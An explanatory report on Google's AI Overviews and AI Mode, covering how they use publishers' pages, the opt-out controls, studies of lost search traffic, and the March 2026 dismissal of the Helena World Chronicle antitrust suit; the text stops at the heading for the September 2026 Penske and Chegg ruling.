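# What publishers can still do about Google's AI search after the Penske and Chegg dismissals

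## How Google's AI search uses publishers' pages, and which laws apply

On 30 September 2026, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., dismissed two antitrust lawsuits against Google over AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that Google shows above or among its ordinary search results. The plaintiffs were Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, and the education technology company Chegg.

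Mehta granted Google's motions to dismiss, ending the cases at the start because the complaints would not amount to valid legal claims even if every fact in them were true. According to The A.V. Club's *Judge tosses out antitrust lawsuits against Google*, he found only that the two companies had not pleaded enough facts to establish the particular antitrust violations they alleged, and he wrote that the wider economic problem was one for Congress or regulators. He did not rule on copyright. *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) went further than the ruling, describing the judge as saying that antitrust laws don't apply to AI summaries of news stories.

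Google uses the same page in several ways, and different laws apply to different uses. A publisher's remaining options therefore depend on which use it objects to.

### One article's path through Google

SheKnows, a Penske-owned site, advises parents on which infant formulas are safest and most nutritious. Penske Media's *Complaint* (2025) cites that advice as an example of the writing most valuable to Google's AI answers. Suppose SheKnows has just published a new article of this kind.

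Googlebot, the program that collects pages for Google Search, crawls the article by requesting it from the SheKnows server and taking a copy. Before fetching anything, Googlebot checks the site's robots.txt, a text file in which the owner lists the parts of the site that particular crawlers should not fetch. Google uses the same crawling infrastructure for many products. A November 2025 entry in the *Changelog* for its crawling documentation lists Search, Shopping, News, Gemini and AdSense.

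Google then analyses the copy and stores it in the Search index, the database it searches instead of the live web. Penske told the court that Google had indexed 6.7 million of Penske's web addresses. When somebody types a query, Google's ranking systems choose and order pages from the index. The SheKnows article may appear as a headline, a link and a snippet (a line or two of preview text). For years the process more or less stopped there, and a reader who wanted the rest had to click the link.

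Google may also use the article to train a language model. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. Google tells site owners that its generative search models use publicly accessible, crawlable content "to learn patterns". Developers can then fine-tune the model, which is a further, narrower round of training. All of this happens before the user asks anything, and afterwards the model does not look the article up but relies on the numbers set during training.

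Grounding happens when a user asks a question. Google, which also calls it retrieval-augmented generation, says its core ranking systems fetch relevant, up-to-date pages from the Search index, and the model uses them to write a response with links to supporting pages. The model usually works from more than the user's own words, because it can run several related searches at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model also searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. So the SheKnows article can contribute to an answer even if it would never have ranked near the top for the user's question, because one of the model's related searches can retrieve it.

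The difference between training and grounding matters to news publishers because a story published this morning can't be in a model that Google finished training last spring, but Google can use it to ground an answer this afternoon. Keeping old articles out of training doesn't prevent that use.

The finished text reaches readers in three places:

- **AI Overviews** sit on the ordinary results page. Google shows one only when its systems judge that it adds something to the normal results, and by its own account they often don't appear.
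- **AI Mode** is a conversational search page for longer or more complicated questions, which answers with generated text and links. It may use different models from AI Overviews, and so cite different pages.
- **The Gemini app** is a separate chatbot outside Search. It shares its name with Google's family of language models.

When Google announced its opt-out switch in June 2026, in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, it said AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than one billion.

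The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also distinguishes Search from the chatbot. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) treats AI Overviews and AI Mode as search features, and groups the Gemini assistant with Vertex AI, the cloud service through which other companies build on Google's models. Publishers' problems began with Google's own controls, which followed roughly the same division.

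### What publishers could block before June 2026

Before Google began testing that switch, which removes a site only from the AI search features, the owner of the infant formula article could choose from the following settings.

| Control | What it blocked | Effect on AI Overviews and AI Mode | Cost in ordinary search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| robots.txt rule against Googlebot | Crawling of the page for Search | Google could not read the text to summarise it | Google could not read the text to rank it either |
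| noindex | Any listing in Search | Page excluded | Page gone from results |
| nosnippet | All preview text | Page not eligible to appear | A bare headline and link |
| max-snippet | Preview text beyond a set length | Less text available | A shorter preview |
| data-nosnippet | Passages the owner marked | Those passages withheld | A preview without those passages |
| Google-Extended | Training of future Gemini models; grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Display and grounding unaffected | None |

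The settings that controlled whether a page appeared in AI Overviews also affected how it appeared in the rest of search. Google's *AI features and your website*, as the guide stood in late May 2026, told site owners to use robots.txt rules for Googlebot because "AI is built into Search and integral to how Search functions." To appear as a supporting link in an AI Overview, a page had to be in the index and eligible for a snippet. A publisher could therefore keep a page out of AI Overviews by giving up its snippet, and Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirms that its controls for featured snippets (the boxed extracts at the top of some results) also apply to AI Overviews. But then the SheKnows article would appear in the ordinary results as a headline with no text under it, while competitors kept their previews. If the publisher changed its mind, the new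 setting would take effect only after Google crawled the page again, which could take anywhere from several days to several months.

Google-Extended, which Search Engine Journal dates to 28 September 2023, is a name that site owners can write into robots.txt to control only what Google does with their pages after fetching them. It has no crawler of its own, so Google's existing crawlers still fetch the pages. Using it did not hurt a site in search because it did not apply to the search features. Google rewrote its description of the setting after publishers asked for clarity, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* reports that Google-Extended affects neither a site's inclusion in Search nor its ranking.

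It is harder to tell whether Google-Extended covered the training of the models behind AI Overviews. In the May 2026 guide, Google described it as a way to limit training and grounding in "some of Google's other systems", which seems to exclude Search. Since June, according to PPC Land's *google gives site owners a toggle to exit ai overviews*, Google has directed site owners who want to limit training of the models that write its AI search answers to the same setting. The two descriptions seem to conflict, and a publisher that turned on Google-Extended in 2024 could not be confident about what it had kept out of which model.

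Google offered no setting that kept an article out of AI Overviews and left its ordinary listing unchanged. A publisher could stay in the index while refusing snippets, and could refuse at least some training through Google-Extended. In *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, the antitrust writer Singh (2026) argues that any publisher wanting a place in the index had to accept both training and grounding, because the same crawlers serve both purposes. This is right about grounding but a little too strong overall. Singh also points out that publishers can block other AI companies' crawlers without affecting their search traffic, which is a large part of why some of those companies have ended up paying for licences.

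Some of this is a general weakness of robots.txt. A technical document from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's standards, describes a "crawl time vs. inference time" problem. Site owners state their preferences when a crawler visits, but one crawl can supply several products, and some of the uses come much later, when a model is answering a question. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* describes a list of ways around this that Google considered when AI Overviews was still called Search Generative Experience (SGE). One option would have let publishers withhold their pages from grounding separately from training. Another would have let them opt out of display in the AI features while Google continued to train on their data. The list doesn't show that either option would have been easy to build, but it suggests that the technology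 didn't force Google to bundle these uses.

### Content in return for traffic

Publishers tolerated crawling because it brought them readers. In its complaint, Penske calls this exchange of access for traffic "the fundamental bargain" behind the open commercial web. Most of Penske's online articles are free, and it earns money when visitors see advertisements, buy something through a link on the page (which pays Penske a commission), or later subscribe. It earns none of this money from readers who get their answer on Google's page and don't visit its site.

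According to Penske, Google then changed the old exchange by requiring publishers that wanted their pages indexed for search to also supply them for summaries that keep readers away. Penske argued that without its monopoly, Google would have to pay separately for the right to republish articles and to train and ground models on them, and publishers would block its crawlers if it refused. Penske added that a separate opt-out would not solve the problem, because AI answers take the best position on the page and push ordinary links down whether or not a publisher takes part.

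Google maintains that it never promised anyone traffic. Its guides for site owners explain what makes a page eligible to appear but do not promise visitors. When Penske sued, Google spokesperson José Castañeda said that Search sends "billions of clicks to sites across the web" every day and that AI Overviews lead people to use it more (quoted in CJR's *The Creative Approach Behind Penske’s AI Lawsuit*, 2025). Google also says that visitors who arrive from a page with an AI Overview tend to stay longer on the site. Neither point fully answers publishers who have lost traffic, because total clicks across the web can hold steady while one publisher loses half its readers, and longer visits make up for fewer visits only if they are a lot longer.

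Singh notes that Google was answering questions directly, through featured snippets, knowledge panels and "People Also Ask" boxes, well before it had AI Overviews. This history supports the publishers' account of a deal that steadily got worse, but it also suggests that nobody had ever fixed the terms. Mehta took Google's side on this point, writing that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*).

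### What each body of law covers

**US antitrust law.** Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 prohibits monopolisation. A company can legally hold a monopoly it won by having a better product, but it can't win or keep one by shutting out competition. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private companies can all sue. Private companies can recover three times their losses, but they need antitrust standing, which requires an injury of the kind antitrust law exists to prevent, so a publisher has to prove more than that Google took its readers.

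Publishers could use an earlier ruling to argue that Google had monopoly power. In August 2024, in a case brought by the Justice Department and a group of states, Mehta himself ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search, chiefly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default. He put Google's share at 89.2% of US queries, and at 94.9% on mobile devices. Penske relied on that decision from the first paragraph of its complaint, which refers to Google's "adjudicated monopoly". But the 2024 case was about default placement and did not decide whether Google had also used its power unlawfully against the websites it indexes, so Penske and Chegg had to establish that themselves.

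**US copyright law.** A court asks whether Google, whatever its market power, copied protected expression without permission and, if so, whether the copying was fair use. Judges weigh four fair use factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much was taken, and the effect on the market for the original. Copyright protects wording, not facts, so an AI Overview that explains in new wording which formulas contain iron may show the reader nothing protected, even though Google earlier copied the whole article to index it or train a model. Mailyn Fidler, a law professor at the University of New Hampshire, gave CJR a similar reason in 2025 for thinking a copyright claim against AI Overviews would be hard to win. Copyright owners must sue in federal court themselves; no regulator brings the civil case for them.

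**European competition law.** Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. Like US law, it covers shutting out rivals, but it also covers exploitative abuse, meaning unfair prices or terms that a dominant firm imposes on its customers or suppliers, even when no rival suffers. The ban on exploitative abuse has no real counterpart in US antitrust law, and it fits the publishers' grievance rather better than anything in the Sherman Act. The European Commission and national competition authorities enforce Article 102, and injured companies can sue in national courts. Britain has its own competition law, and a 2024 Act also lets the CMA designate a company as having strategic market status and then impose binding rules on its conduct, without first proving that it broke any law. The CMA designated Google in general search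 on 10 October 2025.

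## How much traffic publishers have lost, 2024 to 2026

Estimates of how much traffic websites lose to AI Overviews range from about 5% to 89%, mainly because the studies measure different things. Some measure the click-through rate, the share of a search result's appearances that end in a click. Others count referrals, or visits from Google. A site's click-through rate can halve on searches that show an AI Overview while its total referrals fall much less, because many searches don't show one.

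### Searches with and without a summary

In April 2025, Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, estimated that an AI Overview cut clicks to the top-ranking page by 34.5%. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026), its February 2026 update, raised the estimate to 58%. The update compared average desktop click-through rates in December 2023, before AI Overviews launched in the US, with those in December 2025, using 150,000 keywords that produced an overview and 150,000 informational keywords that didn't.

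Comparing the two dates removes any fixed difference between the two sets of keywords. If people always clicked less on simple factual questions, they did so in 2023 too. The comparison can't remove a change that hit one set harder, such as Google adding other boxes to the same pages. The 58% applies only to the top result on searches with an overview, not to websites' total traffic. The worsening trend may also have stopped. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), a marketing agency's study of 53 brands and 5.47 million queries, had predicted a continued decline but found that click-through rates levelled off in early 2026.

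Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 different Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had let an app record their browsing. Of these searches, 18% produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a link inside the summary on 1%. When it had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

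Pew re-ran the panellists' searches in April without having seen their screens, so it probably put some searches in the wrong group, which would tend to shrink the measured gap. Differences in the kind of search are a bigger problem. Somebody who types a newspaper's name wants to visit its site and gives Google little to summarise, while somebody asking the date of a public holiday may not need a website. PPC Land reported that Google complained of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

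Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed Pew's data using a regression that controls for query length and grammar and for each person's clicking habits. For short, plain queries, the odds of a click were still about half as high when an AI overview appeared. The gap was somewhat smaller for longer queries. They make no causal claim because these controls can't fully capture what a searcher wanted.

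### Referrals to news sites

Publishers' own traffic counts also fell. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by the trade body Digital Content Next, in which the median publisher's Google Search referrals over eight weeks in mid-2025 were 10% lower than a year earlier.

Chartbeat, which counts visits to publishers' sites, found a steeper drop. Across more than 2,500 sites, Google search referrals fell by a third in the year to November 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*). For US publishers the fall was 38%, PPC Land reports. Since May 2023, though, search referrals had fallen only 21% worldwide and 22% in the US. If both US figures are right, US referrals in November 2024 must have been about a quarter above their May 2023 level. The presidential election made that a busy news month, which made the following year's decline look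 worse.

The election probably isn't the main explanation, because comparing December 2024 with December 2025 gives almost the same result. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% between those months. But average weekly page views from all sources fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios calls normal for a year without a big election.

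Referral counts also don't show why traffic fell. Page views from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, fell 15% between the two Decembers, and AI Overviews can't have intercepted those readers, because Discover shows articles without anyone searching. Some people may have moved to social media or searched less. Nic Newman, who wrote the Reuters Institute report with the November figures, said it was unclear how much of the fall was due to AI Overviews and noted that Google had mostly kept them off hard news. AI Overviews have affected lifestyle publishers more, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI search results have publishers on the back foot to maintain audiences* (2026).

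The same caution applies to figures from single companies. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the CMA that its click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025, which is a worst-case figure (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). The digital publisher Ziff Davis reported a fall of about 37% in referrals from Google's unpaid results (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). This is close to the Chartbeat average, and it likewise doesn't show what caused the fall.

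### Isolating the effect of AI Overviews

Measuring the effect of AI Overviews on traffic requires an estimate of what traffic would have been without them. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates this by comparing English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages. Google launched AI Overviews for all US users in May 2024, before most other countries had them, and English Wikipedia has far more American readers than other language editions. If the English articles lost traffic after the launch and the others did not, AI Overviews are a plausible cause.

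The first version of the paper, from February 2026, compared total page views with the Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese editions of Wikipedia and put the loss at about 15%. A later version counts only visits from search engines and uses the German and French editions for comparison. It finds a fall of 5.45% against German and 4.82% against French, or about 100 million fewer search visits a month. A test that treated March 2024 as the launch date found no significant effect, which suggests that the decline didn't start earlier. But the result depends heavily on the comparison language, since a comparison with Japanese, over a shorter period, gives a fall of 16.53%. Google disputes the referral measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

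A 5% loss across Wikipedia could reflect a much larger loss on searches where an overview appeared, because the average also includes readers outside the US and the many searches that produced no overview.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured that larger effect directly in a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 US adults, who were paid to keep an extension in their desktop Chrome browser for two weeks. The extension removed every AI Overview for 374 of them and moved the other results up. It left Google unchanged for another 396 and sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. In the first two groups, over 95% noticed no change or weren't sure.

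About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it, a 38% drop. The share of searches with no such click was 72% when the overview was shown and 54% when it was hidden. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, as expected if the extension had no other effect. PPC Land reports that a June 2026 revision put the drop in clicks at 39.8%.

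These counts include clicks on the overview's citations. Radsch says in *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) that the citations produced only about 7% of outbound clicks on those searches. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and was the discussant when the paper was presented at a webinar.

Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search when an overview appeared there, and the first three results lost the most. Overviews lower on the page made no difference to clicks. Because Google chooses the position, this may partly reflect differences in the kinds of questions that get overviews at the top and lower down.

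People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, but many dropped out or installed another extension to get ordinary results back, and Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory. The sample was also smaller than the roughly 1,500 people they had planned for in their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). They found no change in ad clicks but warn that they could have missed a small one.

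The experiment is the best evidence so far that AI Overviews cause people to click less. It provides little evidence about phones or about habits that take months to form. Its results are an average across all kinds of websites, so news sites may have lost more or less. The experiment hid overviews completely, which no single publisher can do, so its results can't be used to predict what one site would gain by opting out.

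The experiment's figures also imply that AI Overviews removed very roughly 15% of all outbound clicks from search. Losing 0.23 clicks on 42% of searches averages out to about 0.10 clicks per search, out of roughly 0.63. If news sites lost a similar share, AI Overviews could explain a good part of the one-third fall in Chartbeat's data, but probably not all of it.

Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026. An Ahrefs study of 963 domains, described in *AI Overviews* (Fernandez, 2026), compared the 28 days before the launch with the nine days after it. Median clicks fell 8.8% and the median click-through rate fell 5.7%. Among domains where more than 20% of searches triggered a summary, the median click-through rate fell 23.1%. The larger fall at these more exposed sites is consistent with the new features causing the decline. But nine days is a very short period, and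 late July is holiday season in France, so the drop in total clicks is weaker evidence than the drop in click-through rates.

### Google's reply

Google gave its fullest answer in an August 2025 blog post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). Reid, Google's head of Search, wrote that total clicks from unpaid results had been "relatively stable year-over-year". Reid also wrote that people are searching more and that Google sends slightly more "quality clicks" than before, meaning clicks after which the user doesn't quickly go back. The post acknowledges that some sites have lost traffic while others, especially forums, videos and podcasts, have gained it.

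The post contains no click counts or charts. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* criticised the lack of data, and Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that AI Overviews had launched in the US more than a year earlier. Google was therefore comparing two years that both had AI Overviews, at least in the US, so a drop soon after launch would hardly show up.

In July 2026 Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, wrote that AI features in Search alone were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week". PPC Land noted that he gave no total for comparison. If "billions" means two or three billion, that is about one click a week for each of the 2.5 billion monthly users Google reports for AI Overviews.

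Total clicks could still be stable if extra searches make up for fewer clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how much people searched, but two weeks may be too short to see one.

The evidence against Google's claim about quality is stronger. In the revised paper, people who clicked through to a website stayed about as long, and went back about as often, whether or not they had seen AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen write that this seems to contradict Google's public claims. The results might differ on phones or in other countries, but Google hasn't published its own data.

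### The losses Chegg and Penske alleged

When Chegg sued Google in February 2025, it told investors that non-subscriber traffic was 49% lower in January than a year earlier, compared with an 8% fall in the second quarter of 2024. Its revenue for the last quarter of 2024 fell 24%, to $143.5 million.

AI Overviews probably account for some of Chegg's lost traffic. Students ask questions, and in Pew's data 60% of searches that began with a question word produced an AI summary. But even if every search leading to Chegg had shown an overview at the top of the page, the average effect in the experiment would have cut clicks by 47%. Homework questions may well lose more clicks than average, since a complete answer leaves no reason to click. Students can also take these questions straight to a chatbot. In May 2023, a year before AI Overviews launched, Chegg told investors that ChatGPT was hurting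 its growth in new customers.

Penske said in its complaint that about 20% of Google searches linking to its sites showed an AI Overview, and that by the end of 2024 its income from shopping commissions had fallen by more than a third from its peak. If the overviews cut clicks on those searches by 40%, Penske would lose about 8% of its visits from Google. The loss could be larger for its shopping guides if searches leading to them showed overviews more often, but the fall in commissions very likely had other causes too, such as changes in Google's rankings or in what people were buying. The independent studies make it believable that AI Overviews hurt both Penske and Chegg, but they don't support blaming AI Overviews for all of either company's loss.

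### What the evidence can prove

In September 2025, when Judge Mehta set the remedies in the government's search monopoly case, he declined to give publishers a way to keep their content out of Google's AI products. No publisher had testified, and he wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch argues that the experiment now provides that evidence, too late for that case but in time for the regulators examining Google's AI search in the EU, the UK, Brazil and India. Regulators such as the UK's CMA can use it most directly, because they don't have to prove a breach of the law first.

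In a lawsuit, the same findings can help a publisher show that it was injured and that AI Overviews caused at least part of the injury. They are also relevant to market harm, one of the fair use factors in a copyright case, though an average over thousands of searches doesn't show that a particular summary replaced a particular article.

Lost clicks alone don't show that Google broke the Sherman Act, because a search engine with no market power could also take clicks from websites by answering questions on its own page. Agarwal and Sen write that their study doesn't address market definition or exclusionary conduct, "nor does it establish an antitrust violation".

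## The first antitrust suit and its dismissal in March 2026

Helena World Chronicle, a company with two local newspapers in Arkansas, brought Google's AI summaries before Judge Mehta earlier than Penske and Chegg did. It sued Google in the same Washington court on 11 December 2023, when Google was still testing AI Overviews under the name Search Generative Experience. According to Helena's original complaint, the *Helena World* website averaged about 1,530 visitors a month, 402 of whom came from Google Search.

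Helena sued for itself and for a proposed class of news and reference publishers. When Google asked Mehta to dismiss the case, Helena rewrote its claims instead of defending them. Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers' *Amended Complaint* (2024), filed that May, added Emmerich, a Mississippi company with 25 print newspapers and 22 news websites, as a second plaintiff. It also narrowed the class to US publishers of text-based online news whose sites Google had indexed since 1 November 2019. In *Newspaper publishers join class action suit against Google*, the trade association America's Newspapers invited other publishers to join. The owners of dozens of newspapers did so, according to Dudley's *Publishers lose Google case, for now* (2026).

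These companies had little choice but to deal with Google. It supplied a third of the *Helena World*'s online traffic and almost 80% of the traffic to the *Tate Record*, one of Emmerich's sites. The next two search engines, DuckDuckGo and Brave, each sent Emmerich less than 0.2% of its traffic. Andrew Bagley, Helena's publisher, told Dudley about a story based on police bodycam footage that only his paper had obtained. Somebody copied the video to YouTube, and searches for the story showed the YouTube page first and Helena's article on the second page of results.

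The publishers asked for triple damages and an injunction. They wanted publishers to be able to opt out of the AI summaries without losing their place in Google's results, which is close to what Google's opt-out switch later offered. They also wanted Google to get publishers' consent before training models on their sites, share its chatbot training data with rivals, improve its advertising payments and invest in smaller publishers. They asked for a committee of neutral experts to report on compliance every year.

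The plaintiffs claimed that Google had unlawfully monopolised general search, monopolised or tried to monopolise online news, tied search traffic to the supply of news, bought companies that strengthened its dominance, and paid Apple to stay out of the search business. Mehta dismissed all five claims in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 20 March 2026.

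### Standing in the search market

As private plaintiffs, the publishers needed antitrust standing, which required more than showing that Google had cost them money. Mehta asked whether they took part in the market where Google had restrained competition and whether they had lost money there.

The rule exists because one violation can hurt many people, some of them only indirectly. If a restaurant chain illegally drives a competitor out of business, the competitor's fish supplier loses money too. Courts generally let the competitor sue but not the supplier, because the supplier's loss results from the competitor's.

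Helena and Emmerich first argued that they were suppliers, providing articles for Google's index in exchange for traffic, and that with real competition in search they could have bargained with other search engines for better terms. Mehta replied that this put them in the fish supplier's position. The publishers had defined the search market as the search engines that consumers use to look things up. Those harmed in that market were rival search engines, which Google's default deals had shut out, and consumers, who were left with less choice. The publishers' own losses were "lost profits from diverted customers", higher costs and missing licence fees, which they suffered as news publishers.

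Suppliers can sue when buyers restrain competition, for example by forming a cartel to hold down the price they pay. This was probably the publishers' best argument for standing. A single dominant buyer can push prices down much as a cartel can, and the publishers' tying claim alleged a "monopsony undercharge" for their content, meaning that Google used its power as a buyer to underpay them. But they never defined a market for buying news content in which Google was the dominant buyer. Mehta noted that they had said little more than that suppliers sometimes have standing.

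The publishers also called themselves purchasers, since customers overcharged by a monopolist are natural antitrust plaintiffs. On this account, Google sold them search traffic and they paid with their articles. Mehta could not see how they could be both purchasers and suppliers. As suppliers, they received traffic as payment for their articles, and he wrote that the traffic could not be both the payment and the thing bought.

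This objection is weaker than it looks, because each side in a barter is both a buyer and a seller. A farmer who swaps eggs for flour has sold eggs and bought flour. The publishers' account therefore makes sense if they and Google really were bartering. Mehta did not rest his decision on the contradiction, though. He also considered the purchaser theory by itself and found no facts showing that a barter had taken place.

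A purchase requires an agreement, and the publishers had not described one, written or oral. They had even called themselves "unwitting suppliers", which is hard to reconcile with having made a deal. Their best evidence was a 2010 remark by a Google News manager, who spoke of "a balance" between the benefit Google gets from indexing articles and the traffic publishers get in return. The remark shows that both sides gained, but two parties can gain from an arrangement without either owing the other anything. Mehta wrote that Google copies pages without giving money or traffic in exchange, and that publishers leave their sites open in the hope that people will click. He concluded that they are "in no sense purchasers in that scenario".

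Mehta didn't doubt that the two companies had lost money; the problem was that the loss was not in the search market. The subheading of *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) says they could not prove harm, but they didn't have to prove anything at this stage. Dudley quotes Mehta as acknowledging that unpaid use of articles "self-evidently benefits Google and harms online news sites". That quotation comes from the background section of the opinion, where Mehta was summarizing the publishers' allegations, which he had to assume were true.

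### The 66% share of online news

The publishers plainly take part in the market for online news, and Google did not contest their standing to bring that claim. But although a court had already found that Google monopolised search, nobody had found that it monopolised news.

The publishers tried to show this with market share, using estimates from Semrush, a company that measures web traffic, of US visits to 215 "major online news outlets" between March 2023 and March 2024. Google.com, including Google News and the Gemini chatbot (then called Bard), had 472.5 billion visits, and YouTube had 295.3 billion. Together they had 767.8 billion, about 66% of the total for all 215 sites. Mehta's opinion gives the Google.com figure as 427.5 billion, apparently because two digits were swapped; MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out News Publishers' Monopoly Claims Against Google* gives it as approximately 472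 billion.

The publishers' list of "news outlets" also included Reddit, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram and the search engines or portals Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, and they counted every visit to any of these sites as a visit for news. Mehta called it "utterly fanciful" to infer a share of the news market from these visits. He pointed out that this method would treat somebody who watched an old music video on YouTube or joined a Reddit discussion of the best cookies in Washington as consuming online news. Google's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024) gives another example, a search for the height of King George III.

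Mehta cited figures from the government's case showing that nearly 12% of Google searches are navigational, meaning the user only wants to reach a particular website, and about 20% are commercial. The publishers had cited a Google expert as testifying that the remaining 80% or so sought information, and used this as evidence that news was central to Google's business. Mehta said this "grossly mischaracterizes" the testimony, because the 80% covered every search that wasn't commercial. The count also seemed to include only visits made through a browser, so it left out people who read *The New York Times* or CNN in an app.

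The publishers answered that Google's lead was so large that it would dominate even after a correction. "Maybe, maybe not," Mehta wrote. The publishers' chart gives a rough idea of what they would have needed to show. Excluding social networks, search engines, portals and Wikipedia, the sites in it had roughly 120 billion visits combined. Google would have matched that total if about one in six visits to Google.com and YouTube had been for news. That share is conceivable, but the publishers didn't estimate the real one. Google also reminded the court that Helena's original complaint had ranked Google News as only the 16th most popular news site in the world. The rewritten complaint left that ranking out.

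Even a better number might not have been enough, because monopoly power also requires barriers that keep competitors out. Without them, a company that raises its prices or lets its product get worse will lose customers to new competitors. The publishers had conceded that it is "relatively easy to enter the online news market". They added that many entrants fail and that Google's free use of their reporting makes survival harder, but Mehta did not think this showed that Google could keep new rivals out. He did not decide whether online news is a proper antitrust market.

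Mehta had accepted little more than this in *Fotobom*, a 2024 case about keyboard apps for Android phones. He said it was a close call, but let the plaintiff proceed on the inference that Google had over half the market. That plaintiff had at least counted the right product, by comparing downloads of Google's keyboard with downloads of rival keyboards.

### The tying claim and the Gemini footnote

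Tying means selling one product only to buyers who also take a second, separate product. *Fotobom* gives an example of a plausible tie, in which phone makers and carriers that wanted Google's bundle of essential apps allegedly had to install its keyboard too.

Helena and Emmerich said that Google sold search traffic only to publishers that also supplied news for it to republish and use in AI. One of their examples was that Google required a permanent, royalty-free licence to the content that publishers submitted through its search optimisation tools. Mehta accepted for the sake of argument that Google had forced such terms on them, but said they did not amount to a tie, because the publishers were supplying the news and Google, if anyone, was buying it. Lawyers call such an arrangement reciprocal dealing, and it became much more important in the Penske case.

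In their reply to Google's motion, the publishers' lawyers said they had described the claim "inartfully" and had meant that Google tied AI Overviews to Search. Plaintiffs can't rewrite a complaint in a later brief, so Mehta treated the original claim as abandoned. He analysed the new version anyway, and that analysis is the most important part of his opinion for AI search.

Whether two things are separate products depends on customer demand, not on how closely they work together. A court asks whether enough people want the second thing on its own to make it efficient to sell separately. Google's results page can contain ordinary links, advertisements, specialised results and an AI Overview. Mehta found it hard to imagine demand for one of these apart from demand for Google Search as a whole. He reasoned that if AI Overviews were a separate product, every other kind of result might be one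 too. The publishers had also weakened their own argument by listing AI Overviews as a "search feature" alongside featured snippets and the "People Also Ask" box.

Mehta's reasoning fits a summary that appears on a results page without anyone asking for it, but fits less well with the demand for AI-written answers, which people now also get from several stand-alone chatbots. The publishers might have argued that AI Overviews serves the same demand, but Mehta said they did little more than assert that it was a separate product. Their complaint also predates AI Mode, and Mehta did not say whether he would treat AI Mode as part of Search too.

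The judge suspected that the publishers really had the Gemini chatbot in mind, and wrote in a footnote that Gemini "may very well be a separate product". It doesn't appear on the results page, Google launched it to compete with ChatGPT, and people use it for things they wouldn't use a search engine for. PPC Land calls this passage "an instruction manual" for publishers' lawyers and suggests the analysis might have been different if the publishers had clearly named Gemini.

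That reads too much into the footnote, because Mehta also tested the claim with Gemini as the tied product, and it still failed. Publishers don't buy Gemini or the answers it writes, and they had not claimed to receive any traffic from it. They could say at most that Google made them supply articles for it, which again made them suppliers. Mehta raised another difficulty in a separate footnote. An arrangement like this harms competition mainly when it deprives the defendant's rivals of something they need, and Bing and DuckDuckGo could still collect the same articles for their own AI products.

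### Old acquisitions and the end of the case

The publishers also challenged Google's purchases of Android in 2005, YouTube in 2006 and DeepMind, an AI company, in 2014. This challenge failed partly for the reasons above and partly because it came too late. The law allows four years to seek damages. The publishers argued that this period began only in 2023, when Google brought out its chatbot and began testing AI summaries, but Mehta held that adding AI features to a business does not restart the period. He wrote that the purchases "may very well have been anticompetitive" but that the claims were now "stale". Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers' 'Monopoly Broth' Antitrust Claims* (2026) mentions the time limit without saying that it applied only to these acquisitions. The claim about Apple failed for lack of standing because it concerned the search market.

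PPC Land reported that Mehta dismissed the case with prejudice, so Helena and Emmerich can't file the same claims again with better facts and can only appeal. Bagley told Dudley that his group might do that. But Mehta had never certified the class, so his judgment did not stop other publishers from suing. Penske's and Chegg's cases were already before him, and their lawyers now knew which arguments he had rejected.

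## The ruling of 30 September 2026 in the Penske and Chegg cases

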